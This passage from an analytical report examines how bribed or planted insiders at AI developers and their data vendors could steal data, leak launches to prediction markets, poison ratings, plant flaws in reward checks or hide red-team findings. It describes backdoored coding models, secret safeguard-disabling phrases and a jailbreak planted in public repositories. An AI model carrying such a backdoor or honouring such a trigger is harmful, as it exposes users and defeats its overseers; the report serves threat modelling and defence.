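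The government raised pay without stepping up enforcement, which could explain why bribes didn't fall, but not why they grew. The bribe calculation partly explains the increase, since an official with more to lose should demand more per bribe, but that official should also take fewer bribes in total. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang prefer the explanation that officers judged their income against a target, and that the raise increased the target. They credit the idea to Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra, who told them that the raise had made policemen more important people, and that important people need high incomes.

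The Ghanaian result may not apply well to match-fixing or AI. A policeman at a checkpoint chooses whom to stop and names a price, dozens of times a week. A tennis umpire or a data labeler usually has to wait for someone to offer a bribe, and can't earn more by asking more people.

Better pay has coincided with less corruption where officials had reason to fear getting caught. *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) compared 90 government departments in Hong Kong between 1974 and 2019. A single anti-corruption agency covered them all, so enforcement differed little between departments. When a department's average pay rose by 10 percent, convictions fell by 10 to 18 percent over the next one to three years, and the total amount of bribes that its staff solicited or accepted fell by 4 to 5 percent. Prosecutions fell by only 2 percent. If higher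 pay mainly made officials more honest, prosecutions and convictions should fall by similar amounts, so the results call for some caution. Convictions may have fallen partly because better-paid officials can afford better lawyers.

The relationship disappeared in the years around 1997, when Britain handed Hong Kong over to China and people doubted that strict enforcement would last. It returned once they saw that enforcement had not changed. The agency operated throughout, so the relationship seems to have depended on whether officials expected it to keep operating. Bris and colleagues also note that most laboratory experiments find less bribe-taking at higher pay. Those experiments generally include a real risk of losing everything, which many workplaces do not.

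Pay may also change who applies for a job. In many European countries a mayor's salary rises at set population thresholds, so a town just above a threshold pays its mayor more than a similar town just below. *Revisiting the Link between Politicians' Salaries and Corruption* (Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani, 2026) used 97 such thresholds in 11 countries and scored more than 2.4 million public contracts on warning signs of corruption, such as a single bidder or a very short deadline. Crossing a threshold raised a mayor's pay by about 15 percent on average. Where nothing else changed at the threshold, the corruption-risk score fell by about two thirds, but that estimate rests on only 165 municipalities. Across all thresholds, including many where other policies also changed, the score fell by about 5 percent.

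Data from Italy and Portugal, where mayors face term limits, suggested that the better salary worked mainly by attracting different candidates. If the same is true of ordinary employees, a raise would do little to change how current staff behave, and its benefits would arrive slowly as new staff replaced them. However, mayors are very different from low-level insiders because they are public figures with careers to protect. Warning signs in a contract also do not prove that anyone took a bribe.

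For an employer, the most reasonable reading is that better pay can reduce corruption if workers believe they might get caught and lose the job, but it is a poor substitute for checking their work. Klasnja and colleagues note that corrupters can respond to higher pay with bigger bribes, so better pay will deter those who want a cheap favor more than those with a great deal at stake.

### Reasons other than low pay

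It is harder to establish whether low pay explains who accepts a bribe. None of these studies of real workplaces followed poorly paid and well-paid people who had received the same offer, and several other explanations would fit the record of convictions about as well.

Debt is the strongest alternative to poor pay as an explanation for who takes bribes. The formula treats a dollar of wages lost next year as equal to a dollar of bribe today, but someone who must repay a lender by Friday may give next year's wages little weight. Karim Hossam's father had cancer, and one of Rivera's recruits could not afford knee surgery. Both had been poor for some time, so the sudden need may explain when they took bribes better than income does. Salary is also a poor guide to what a person owes, since a well-paid gambler may be more desperate for money than a frugal labeler.

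If a person is threatened with harm they would pay T to avoid, they comply when (1 − p)b + T > p(F + R) + m. In the example above, a threat is enough without a bribe if the worker would pay more than $680 to avoid the harm. Raising pay lifts that figure to $2,120, which might stop a petty blackmailer but not someone who threatens the worker's family. Higher pay can also make threats more likely, if corrupters turn to them once bribes become too expensive.

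Resentment depends on what people think they deserve. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang describe a "fair wage" theory in which officials take bribes until their income reaches a level they consider fair. Ghana's police had been the worst-paid public servants in the country, so if the theory were right, doubling their pay ought to have reduced their bribes, unless even the new salary seemed unfair. Other public employees resented the raise, and some picketed or went on strike because they hadn't received one. Yet customs officers, who were also left out, took smaller bribes after July 2010. This is weak evidence against resentment as a general cause, though we can infer little from it about one embittered employee. Raising pay for a sensitive job may still create a grievance among employees who don't get the raise.

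The evidence for social ties is stronger. In sumo, wrestlers live and train in groups called stables. A wrestler's chance of winning a must-win bout rose by about three percentage points for every 10-point increase in the win rate of wrestlers in other must-win bouts between the same two stables. Duggan and Levitt take this as a sign that stables, as well as individuals, traded favors. An offer from a friend can seem less risky because it is less likely to be a trap, and it can make the act seem normal and so feel less wrong. Relatives may also add pressure. In Ghana, families might have expected more from officers whose pay had doubled, although the researchers doubted that this alone could explain the larger bribes.

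Job insecurity often accompanies low pay, but it enters the formula separately. Suppose a labeler on a two-week project gets a generous raise of $5 an hour. Over 80 hours, the raise gives them $400 more to lose, which at a 10 percent chance of detection increases the smallest bribe they would accept by only $44. A year of steady work at $1 an hour more than they could earn elsewhere is worth about $2,000, and the risk of losing it would add $222. If the calculation is roughly right, an employer could make short-term workers harder to bribe by keeping them longer, without paying them a high wage.

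## Who bribes staff at technology firms, and what would they want from an AI developer?

Outsiders have bribed junior staff at technology companies for years, usually to get at customer records or payment systems. In one of the best-documented recent cases, the bribes went to customer support agents for Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange. Many of the agents worked for TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company with an office in Indore, India. Rich technology companies also use intermediaries to hire distant workers for data labeling, and TaskUs itself sells data-labeling services to AI companies.

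### The Coinbase case

On May 11, 2025, Coinbase received an email from someone who claimed to have its customers' data and wanted money to keep it private. Coinbase (2025) told US regulators in a filing that week that the sender had apparently paid several support workers outside the United States to collect data from systems they used in their jobs. Those systems showed names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. They did not give the workers customers' passwords or any way to move customers' money. The sender demanded $20 million, according to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025). The company refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

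The thieves wanted the data so they could contact customers, pose as Coinbase staff and talk them into handing over their cryptocurrency. An agent with no access to customers' money could therefore still give thieves the data they needed to steal it. Coinbase's entry in the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* lists 69,461 people affected and gives the cause as "insider wrongdoing". The company first estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million, including refunds to customers. Its *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported $307 million in expenses from the theft for that quarter.

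Coinbase has disclosed little about the agents. *Headaches at Coinbase* (Smith, 2025) reports that the company's security chief said only that they all worked in India and that Coinbase had fired them immediately. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) cites an unnamed source who said TaskUs paid its workers in India $500 to $700 a month. The newsletter writer White gives a lower figure, under $5,000 a year. The higher estimate is above India's economic output per person, so the agents may not have been poor by local standards, even if their pay was low by American ones.

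The most detailed allegations come from Coinbase customers who sued TaskUs. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) summarizes their complaint, which alleges that one agent in Indore began stealing data in September 2024, photographed as many as 200 customer accounts in a day, and received $200 a picture. The complaint also alleges that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders and operations managers joined in. TaskUs denies the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data. It has also alleged, without giving details, that some Coinbase employees were involved.

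The alleged price of $200 per photograph is hard to reconcile with the alleged total. According to CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named*, the complaint estimates the bribes at $500,000 or more. $500,000 would pay for 2,500 photographs, but one photograph for each affected customer would have cost almost $14 million. Perhaps some pictures showed many customers, the usual price was lower, or the bribes came to far more than $500,000. Any agent who did get $200 for a picture earned about a third of a month's pay in a few seconds.

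At least two kinds of check caught dishonest agents. Coinbase says its monitoring detected workers opening records without a business reason months before the ransom email. Five former TaskUs employees also told Reuters that a worker in Indore had been seen photographing her screen with her personal phone. The Reuters story, republished by Claims Journal as *Sources Say Coinbase Breach Linked to Customer Data Leak in India* (2025), dates this to January 2025 and says that Coinbase heard about it immediately. TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore that month, and the complaint alleges that it did so because it could not work out who was involved. If TaskUs is right that only two people stole data, more than 200 of those dismissed were not involved.

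Neither check showed Coinbase how large the theft was. The company concluded that the incidents were part of one campaign only after it received the ransom email. This was four months after the discovery in Indore and about eight months after the thefts began, according to the complaint. Firing each dishonest worker as an isolated case had left the buyer free to find others. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced that police in Hyderabad, another Indian city, had arrested a former support agent. The Week (2025) quotes him as predicting "more still to come".

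The buyers were probably young amateurs. Weiss and Roberts exchanged messages with someone who claimed to be one of them, and two security researchers found him credible. He described "the Comm", a loose network of teenagers and people in their twenties. He said his group bribed the agents and collected the data, then gave it to others who were better at deceiving customers, and they agreed to split the proceeds. Another source said the hackers had also approached staff at other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully. So someone who bribes low-level insiders doesn't need the resources of a state, or even a plan for using what the insiders provide.

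### Other buyers and other methods

Bribing a junior worker can give criminals access to money as well as data. C&M Software connects Brazilian financial institutions to Pix, the country's instant-payment system. In July 2025, police in São Paulo arrested a C&M computer operator. They said he had admitted selling his login to thieves for 5,000 reais and carrying out their instructions for another 10,000, a total of less than $3,000. A stranger had first approached him outside a bar. The thieves took at least 541 million reais, or roughly $100 million, from one of C&M's clients.

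Other bribers pay for a service that the insider can perform repeatedly. Starting in 2012, Muhammad Fahd bribed call-center workers at the American telephone company AT&T to unlock phones so that their owners could switch to another network. He later paid workers to install malicious software that let him unlock phones himself. Like Sargsyan, Fahd had good reason to keep his insiders willing to help. One worker received $428,500 over five years. AT&T put its losses at more than $200 million, and in 2021 a judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison.

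Large offers sometimes fail. In 2020 a Russian, Egor Kriuchkov, traveled to Nevada to see a Tesla employee he had met years before. After several days of socializing, he offered the man $500,000, then $1 million, to put malicious software on the company's network so that Kriuchkov's associates could steal data and demand a ransom for it. The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI, and Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty. The Brazilian operator reportedly accepted less than a three-hundredth of the $1 million offer. Two cases can't establish why some people accept bribes and others refuse, but the size of the offer is clearly not the only factor.

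Saudi Arabia recruited insiders at Twitter for information about its critics. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. Prosecutors said an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia before he could be arrested, and a jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent. The Saudis needed people who could look up particular users, and they recruited a manager and an engineer with that access rather than badly paid contractors.

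North Korea usually plants its own workers at companies. Christina Chapman, an American, kept dozens of employers' laptops at her home in Arizona so that North Koreans working remotely would appear to be in the United States. The US Justice Department said the scheme used stolen American identities, reached more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. In 2025, a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. Most of these workers take the jobs for the salary, which helps fund the North Korean government, but some have stolen data and demanded a ransom after losing the job. A planted insider may therefore work at a company for months before stealing data or attempting extortion.

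### What they would want from an AI developer

States have the widest range of motives. A government that obtained a model's weights could remove the model's safeguards, and stolen methods could help its own developers catch up. Banerjee and Aarne also consider states the most likely to tamper with a model's behavior. They imagine Chinese intelligence officers altering a coding model so that it writes exploitable flaws only when it detects American software. If a few models write most of a country's code, changing one of them could expose banks, military contractors and government departments at once. Banerjee and Aarne expect the diplomatic consequences of being caught to restrain states somewhat. Paying a contractor through a middleman might reduce that risk, because investigators who caught the contractor might never find out who had paid.

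The Twitter case suggests that bribers might also want user data. People tell chatbots about their health, politics, employers and legal problems, and developers store many of these conversations. A government that wanted to identify a dissident might pay someone in customer support or abuse investigation to look up one account. This would be easier than stealing weights, and closer to what corrupt insiders at technology companies have already done.

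A competitor would be more interested in methods and data, such as how a developer filters its training text or instructs its labelers. Companies sometimes pay rivals' employees for information. In 2025 an employee at the Irish office of the payroll company Rippling said in a sworn statement that a rival, Deel, had paid him about €5,000 a month to pass on information. Deel denied wrongdoing. But a competitor can often get the same knowledge by hiring the person who has it, which carries much less legal risk than bribery. Sabotaging a rival's model makes even less sense for most companies, since they could lose customers and be prosecuted if they were caught.

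Criminals might want to use a model that its developer restricts to approved customers. If the model is unusually good at finding security flaws, a ransomware gang could pay an employee to share a login or submit questions on the gang's behalf. The gang could use the model for its own attacks or resell access, much as Fahd sold phone unlocking. Stolen weights would still work after the developer cancelled a login, but the thieves would need a lot of computing power to run them.

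Extortion is simpler because the criminals would not need to understand AI and the insider would not need any influence over training. The Coinbase thieves demanded a ransom after taking data they could use to defraud customers, so the ransom would have been additional income. Someone with copies of users' conversations or a developer's internal documents could extort the developer in the same way.

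### Betting on AI companies

An insider can also make money without being bribed, by betting on a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi. People there buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies a 20 percent chance. Someone who knows that a company will release a model tomorrow can buy at 20 cents and gain 80 cents on every contract. These sites list markets on when AI companies will release models and which company will lead a public ranking. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the sites have courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets make prices more informative.

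By early 2026, OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not disclose the person's name or trades. It said its policies forbid employees from using such information for personal gain.

There may have been other cases. In Wired's *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*, Knibbs reports that the trading-data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events. Hours before OpenAI announced its web browser, 13 new accounts together bet more than $309,000, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). If the accounts' owners paid an average of 60 cents a contract and won, they made about $206,000. Like suspicious-betting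 alerts in tennis, such flags are not proof, because anyone who searches thousands of accounts will find some that were just lucky.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential information to make over $1.2 million on Polymarket (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). The alleged bets concerned trends in what people search for, not AI models, according to the Associated Press' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data*. Still, the case suggests that this kind of information can be worth far more than any tennis player in Sargsyan's network received for a set.

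Of these cases, the one most like that of a low-level AI insider happened outside AI. Fortune (2026) reports that a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast traded about $4,000 on markets about the star's videos, with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi noticed, and the employer fired the editor. Tech Times reports a fine of more than $20,000. An editor learns what a video contains before the public does, just as a contractor who tests an unreleased model may learn that a launch is near. The contractor could bet on the launch or sell the tip to a bettor with more money.

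None of these trades required anyone to change an outcome. Seward & Kissel's *When Content Becomes Confidential* (2026), a law firm's note on the Kalshi case, observes that a trader can also "know the future because you control the outcome". An executive who sets a release date could control the outcome by delaying the launch for a day. Someone who works for a public ranking of AI models might do so by altering the recorded scores. That person would have the same opportunity as the corrupt tennis umpires and would not need to work for an AI developer.

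### Could a criminal profit from changing a model?

Banerjee and Aarne name ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as the motives of insiders who tamper with models, and leave out bribes from private buyers. They doubt that tampering is profitable, and consider one scheme for making money from it. If investment firms relied on a model for advice, an attacker could make the model too optimistic about a company, buy its shares, and sell them after the firms' purchases had raised the price. They doubt this would be worth the trouble. The attacker couldn't predict how much the advice would affect trading, would have to time the purchases correctly, and might attract regulators' attention. Simpler financial crimes would take much less work.

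A prediction market removes one of those difficulties, because a bettor can wager directly on a model's ranking without having to move a share price. Lowering a model's score might also be easier than raising it, but a labeler has limited control over the result. Months may pass between the labeler's work and the model's release, and many markets on a ranking open only shortly before release. The developer may also notice and fix the damage before then. Even if the plan worked, the number of people willing to take the other side of the bet would limit the winnings. Bettors gain more from learning about a launch early, which requires no tampering.

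Restricted models create a somewhat better opportunity, since criminals might pay for a hidden phrase that turned off a model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar case, in which a researcher who uses the name Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that later let users get around the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. He did this from outside the company. A criminal who had a secret phrase for a powerful model could sell it many times, but any buyer might leak it, and the developer could then block it. Potential buyers could also use free tricks for evading safeguards instead, or open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

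Their argument is weakest where companies let models handle money or write the software that does. A hidden flaw in payment software could be worth as much to a thief as the login the Brazilian operator sold. In Banerjee and Aarne's example a state exploits the flaws, but a criminal gang could use them for theft or ransom. The gang would still have to influence training, wait for the release, and hope that a worthwhile victim used the model for the right task, whereas a thief who buys a login can start the same day. Tampering will probably remain the less attractive crime while companies have staff who will sell their access for a few thousand dollars.

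## Which jobs at AI developers and their contractors fit the same profile?

Someone seeking to corrupt an insider at an AI developer could choose among people with very different pay and powers. The table compares ten jobs. Visibility means how well the developer knows who the person is and what they do. Reporters and labor groups have studied the people who produce training data, but the ratings for technicians, help-desk staff, administrators and engineers are based more on what such jobs normally involve.

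| Job | Pay and job security | Visibility to the developer | What the person can see | What the person can change | How easily misconduct passes for poor work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data labeler | Low and insecure | Very low | Single tasks, sometimes users' conversations | A tiny share of the ratings | Very easily |
| Expert labeler | Often high, but insecure | Low | Tasks in one field | Scoring guides and model answers | Easily |
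| Quality reviewer | Probably low, and insecure | Low | Many labelers' work | Which work and which workers stay | Easily |
| Team lead at a data vendor | Uncertain | Low to medium | A whole project | Instructions to every labeler | Fairly easily |
| Builder of training environments | Usually high for engineers, lower for gig workers | Low at outside suppliers | Tasks and the checks that score them | What training rewards | Easily, as a bug |
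| Red-teamer or outside evaluator | From nothing for a failed attempt to a good salary | Low for gig workers, high for known evaluators | Models' flaws, sometimes before release | What the developer learns about them | Very easily, by omission |
| Data-center technician | Middling and fairly secure | Low | Machines, but little readable data | Hardware | Fairly easily |
| IT help-desk worker | Low to middling, often outsourced | Low | Staff accounts | Who can log in | Easily, as an honest mistake |
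| Cloud or vendor administrator | Good and fairly secure | Low | Stored data, sometimes from several developers | Files and permissions | With difficulty |
| Junior engineer | High | Medium | Code, data and training runs | The same | Fairly easily |

### Raters on $15 an hour

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. A worker at both medians would earn $22,620 a year if they worked all 52 weeks. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance. The survey recruited through social media and worker networks, so it may have attracted more dissatisfied workers than a random sample would have.

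Hourly rates also leave out unpaid time. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent earned anything while they waited. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews, many of them with contractors for Outlier, a platform owned by the data vendor Scale AI. One man in Britain started at $15 an hour and did 36 hours of paid work and 12 of unpaid training, or about $11.25 an hour overall. Individual workers elsewhere, counting all their unpaid time, estimated their own real pay at around $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. A worker in India earned at most $30 for about 15 hours, then lost that money when Outlier suspended the account.

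Poorly paid labelers may still have something to lose if their other options are worse. A third of the American respondents had a disability, and some couldn't easily work outside the home. But vendors weaken the threat of dismissal by punishing people unpredictably. They had suspended 31 percent of the respondents at some point, usually without pay, and only 14 percent thought the standards for keeping the job were completely clear. Suppose an honest labeler has a 30 percent chance of losing the job this year for no good reason, and the vendor would catch a tenth of the dishonest labelers who would otherwise have kept their jobs. Taking a bribe then raises the chance of dismissal only from 30 to 37 percent.

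Many labelers also have a grievance. About half of the respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent believed it would replace their own.

Labelers sometimes see sensitive material. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and rate possible answers. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs a filter meant to remove personal details. But the filter misses some, and a task may come with a summary of what the user has previously asked for and where they live. Fortune (2025) reported that contractors on Meta projects saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. A dishonest rater could sell the personal information they came across. However, Project Lily's contractors choose from a list of tasks, so they probably can't look up a particular dissident as the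 engineer at Twitter could.

A labeler's influence over the model is much weaker. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose, to sabotage training, and at other times chose at random. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. How much poisoned ratings can change a model is a separate question, but they are hard to recognize because a rater who chooses the worst answer and one who chooses at random both look careless.

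Tired or rushed workers make the same mistakes that a corrupt worker would make on purpose. More than half of the surveyed workers who had a target time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. One was paid for five minutes to review a video that might last three hours. A vendor that investigated every bad rating as possible corruption would mostly find rushed workers.

### Experts who earn more, for a while

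Expert labelers do a different job, often through the same vendors. They include lawyers, chemists, screenwriters and bankers, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports top rates of $150 an hour or more. Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the data vendor Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each per day.

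Jobs labeled "expert" don't always pay that much. Privacy International found listings that offered $23 an hour for expert Finnish speakers and $5.64 for expert Bulgarian writers. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, Casilli doubts that highly qualified specialists have replaced low-paid labelers at Scale AI. Mercor also hires people for ordinary labeling. In late 2025 it ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same work for $16.

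Even high pay may be a weak deterrent if the job won't last. Dzieza describes a copywriter whose first well-paid project stopped two days after she joined and ended within the week. An expert who earns $100 an hour, could earn $30 elsewhere, and expects 40 more hours of work would lose $2,800 if fired. At a 10 percent chance of detection, that adds only $311 to the smallest bribe the expert would accept. A doctor or lawyer who could lose a license has far more at stake than an unemployed screenwriter, but only if the misconduct becomes public.

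Experts probably have more influence per person than general labelers. Many write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. People or models can use one rubric to score many answers, so a mistake in it matters more than one bad rating. Narrow fields also have fewer contributors. When several people rate whether an answer is polite, an honest majority may outvote a corrupt rater, but a single specialist might write every rubric about an obscure tax rule.

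The same narrowness makes misconduct hard to spot. A business expert told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without the relevant knowledge had marked down one of their answers. A reviewer who wrongly rejects good work could also approve a subtle distortion. A biased answer may also fail to stand out where the general standard is low. According to Futurism, internal documents show that contributors to a Scale AI project for Google, supposedly staffed by experts, submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-written text during 11 months in 2023 and 2024.

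### Who is behind the account?

AI developers often buy labeling through several layers of companies. The American survey's 160 respondents named 28 vendors. One of them, GlobalLogic, works on Google products and gets some of its raters from at least seven staffing firms. Google may therefore depend on raters whose employers have no contract with Google.

Vendors also hide the client's name from many workers. This gives the developer some protection, because a corrupter who wants to influence one company's model may not know which workers to approach, and the workers may not know whether they can help. This protection is weaker when the task reveals the client, as a ChatGPT conversation does.

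A developer may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in labeling accounts, driven by the gap in pay rates between rich and poor countries. People in Kenya, for example, work through accounts registered to Europeans or North Americans and share the earnings with the owners. When undercover reporters offered 40 percent of an account's earnings, one Kenyan replied that the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50 percent. A seller claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day.

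Briefly's *AI training is booming* summarizes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling real or fake access. Some of these sellers are frauds, and they have an incentive to exaggerate. The reporters paid $100 for an account and never received it. After they told Meta, it removed about 40 groups and pieces of content.

Account renting makes it easier to plant an insider. An intelligence service could rent an account that had already passed the vendor's checks instead of training someone for years or creating a convincing career. Renting also weakens the protection of having many raters. One man in Kenya said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If those accounts had worked on one project, he would have controlled 40 contributors' worth of ratings. A corrupter could also pay such a manager once instead of recruiting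 each worker, much as Sargsyan relied on the coach Sebastian Rivera to bring him players.

Vendors have become stricter. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it watches for suspicious behavior. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about such measures, announced in its *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and that the company repeatedly demands identity documents and video of their faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). More than 900,000 freelancers use the platform. Scale AI responded that it discloses its practices and obtains contributors' consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

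A French research group found that Outlier's record of keystrokes and mouse movements could recreate a whole work session as a video. Such a video would probably be less useful against a corrupt rater than the microphone recordings that exposed the Tunisian tennis umpires. The umpires had called the true score aloud, but a rater who thinks answer A is better and clicks on answer B leaves no record of the true opinion. The video is more useful for finding accounts that several people share.

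### Reviewers can discard honest work

Vendors hire some contractors to check the others. OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document, and reviewers on them look for poor work and for people who secretly use AI. The reviewers probably don't earn much more than the people they check. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that promotions tended to increase workload more than pay.

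A corrupt reviewer could influence a model more than a corrupt labeler could. If 500 reviewers check 10,000 labelers, each reviewer handles the work of 20 and can skew it without falsifying any ratings. Suppose honest labelers split evenly between two kinds of answer, and a reviewer discards half the ratings that favor one kind. The other kind now has two thirds of the remaining ratings. Because those ratings are all honest, a later investigation of the labelers would find nothing wrong.

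Reviewers can also affect who stays on a project. Cox quotes instructions telling reviewers not to explain to labelers why they suspect AI use, since an explanation would help cheats hide it. This is sensible, but a labeler falsely accused by a corrupt reviewer would have little basis for an appeal. The guidance also tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue, so a dishonest judgment could look like a reasonable one.

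Team leads can influence everyone on a project by changing the instructions. Honest labelers normally dilute the effect of a corrupt one, but they would follow a corrupt instruction. But hundreds of people read the instructions, and someone may keep a copy, so a team lead should run a higher risk of exposure than a reviewer who quietly rejects good work.

Strange instructions are less suspicious on a disorganized project. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that projects often went through three or four revisions of their instructions in quick succession. Mercor's contractors complained to Dzieza about contradictory orders from inexperienced managers, and one who asked for guidance received a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and advice to use his own judgment. If rules change this often, workers may not question a new one that favors a particular company's products.

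### The tasks a model practices on

Gig workers build parts of some reinforcement-learning environments. Mercor assembles teams of consultants, bankers or lawyers to play the staff of an imaginary company and write a hundred or more of its documents. Another team uses the documents to set tasks that a model will fail, and writes the rubrics for scoring the model's answers. One project name included "World No. 133", so there may be hundreds of these simulated workplaces.

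People who write the documents have limited influence, because an odd memo may not affect what the model learns. The person who writes the rubric or the automatic check has much more influence, because training rewards whatever passes. Software engineers who write these checks can usually find well-paid work elsewhere, so they don't fit the low-pay part of the profile well. The developer may know almost nothing about the engineers who work for outside suppliers.

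A deliberate flaw in a check would look like an ordinary bug, so its author could claim it was a mistake. But it is easier to find than a dishonest rating, because another engineer can run the check on answers already known to be right or wrong. The flaw might therefore be caught before it affects the model.

### Testers who leave a flaw out

If someone pays a red-teamer to ignore a way around a model's safeguards, the developer may release the model believing that the safeguards work. The person who paid can then use the flaw or sell it. Like a tennis player who loses a set on purpose, the red-teamer is hard to catch, because honest testers also often miss flaws and nobody can easily tell how much effort they made.

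If a competent tester finds a serious flaw in one session out of ten, about 12 percent of honest, competent testers would find nothing in 20 sessions through bad luck. A developer that treated an empty record as proof of corruption would falsely accuse them.

The harm depends on how many people look for the same flaw. If five testers each have a 30 percent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 83 percent. Bribing one of them lowers it only to 76 percent. But if a single specialist tests a model for one kind of biological or financial misuse, bribing that person cuts the chance from 30 percent to zero.

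Some testers are poorly paid as well. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about two-hour tasks that paid nothing unless the worker got the model to fail. This discourages testers from hiding failures, because they would lose the fee, but someone bribing a tester could match the fee for one task with a small sum. It may also encourage testers to submit trivial failures, which take up reviewers' time.

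Established outside evaluators don't fit the profile of a poorly paid, little-noticed insider. They tend to be salaried specialists whom the developer knows by name, and their employer's reputation depends on trustworthy results. They may, however, have more influence over a decision to release a model.

If the developer stores test sessions, someone else can read the exchange in which a tester triggered a dangerous answer and didn't report it, though the tester could still call this an oversight. A tester who deliberately avoided the weak spot would leave no such exchange.

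### People who keep the systems running

Data-center technicians replace failed parts and move equipment. They often work for the building's owner or a maintenance firm, and the developer may not know their names. They can interrupt a training run, which may be expensive, but they can't easily choose what the model learns. Whether they could get at the weights depends on how the developer stores and encrypts them. A technician could explain a wrongly disconnected cable as an accident more easily than a missing drive.

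Help-desk staff have little access of their own but can restore other people's. When an employee loses a password or security key, the help desk may issue a new one. A corrupt worker could issue one to an outsider posing as a researcher, giving the outsider the researcher's access. The worker could later claim that the caller had tricked them, which does happen to many honest help-desk workers. Companies often outsource this work, as Coinbase did with customer support, so the worker may be in another country and may be paid little by the developer's standards.

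Administrators at cloud providers and data vendors can create accounts, set permissions and move files. They normally earn good salaries, but the developer doesn't employ them and may not know who they are. They may also have access to several clients' data. Both OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have bought data from Mercor. Deliberate misconduct is harder to pass off as a mistake here than in rating work, because systems usually log administrators' actions and few people copy a client's entire dataset to a private computer by accident. Leaving a folder open, however, could be simple carelessness.

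Junior engineers can change code, data and sometimes training runs directly. They are more visible than contractors, because colleagues know them and may review their work. They also usually earn far more than contractors, and a bribe would have to be large enough to justify risking a promising career. A junior engineer is therefore more likely to act out of a grievance, under threat or for a foreign agency than for a few thousand dollars.

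### When AI does part of the work

Many labelers use chatbots despite strict bans. One of Cox's sources called using them the quickest way to lose the job, and said that vendors had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Dzieza met a retail expert whose job was to invent problems that a model couldn't solve. Her time limit had fallen from eight hours to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked other chatbots for help, then had one of them make the result sound more human.

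Vendors spend a lot of effort checking that a human did the work. The instructions Cox obtained forbid reviewers to use AI-detection tools, which the instructions describe as unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously quick work. These checks may catch a lazy labeler who uses AI, but not one who personally writes a dishonest answer.

Better models also need less human help. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to find one problem that the model couldn't solve. The project then ended, and he went five months without work. As developers replace raters with models, influence shifts to the people who write the rating model's instructions or check a sample of its decisions, and their errors could affect millions of ratings.

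Engineering is changing in a similar way. AI models now write most of the code at the leading developers, while engineers increasingly direct and review it. A junior engineer can therefore change more code in a day, colleagues have more code to read, and an engineer who plants a flaw can blame the model. But engineers give the model written instructions, and if the company keeps them, investigators may be able to see whether an engineer asked for the flaw.

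### Which jobs have all three features

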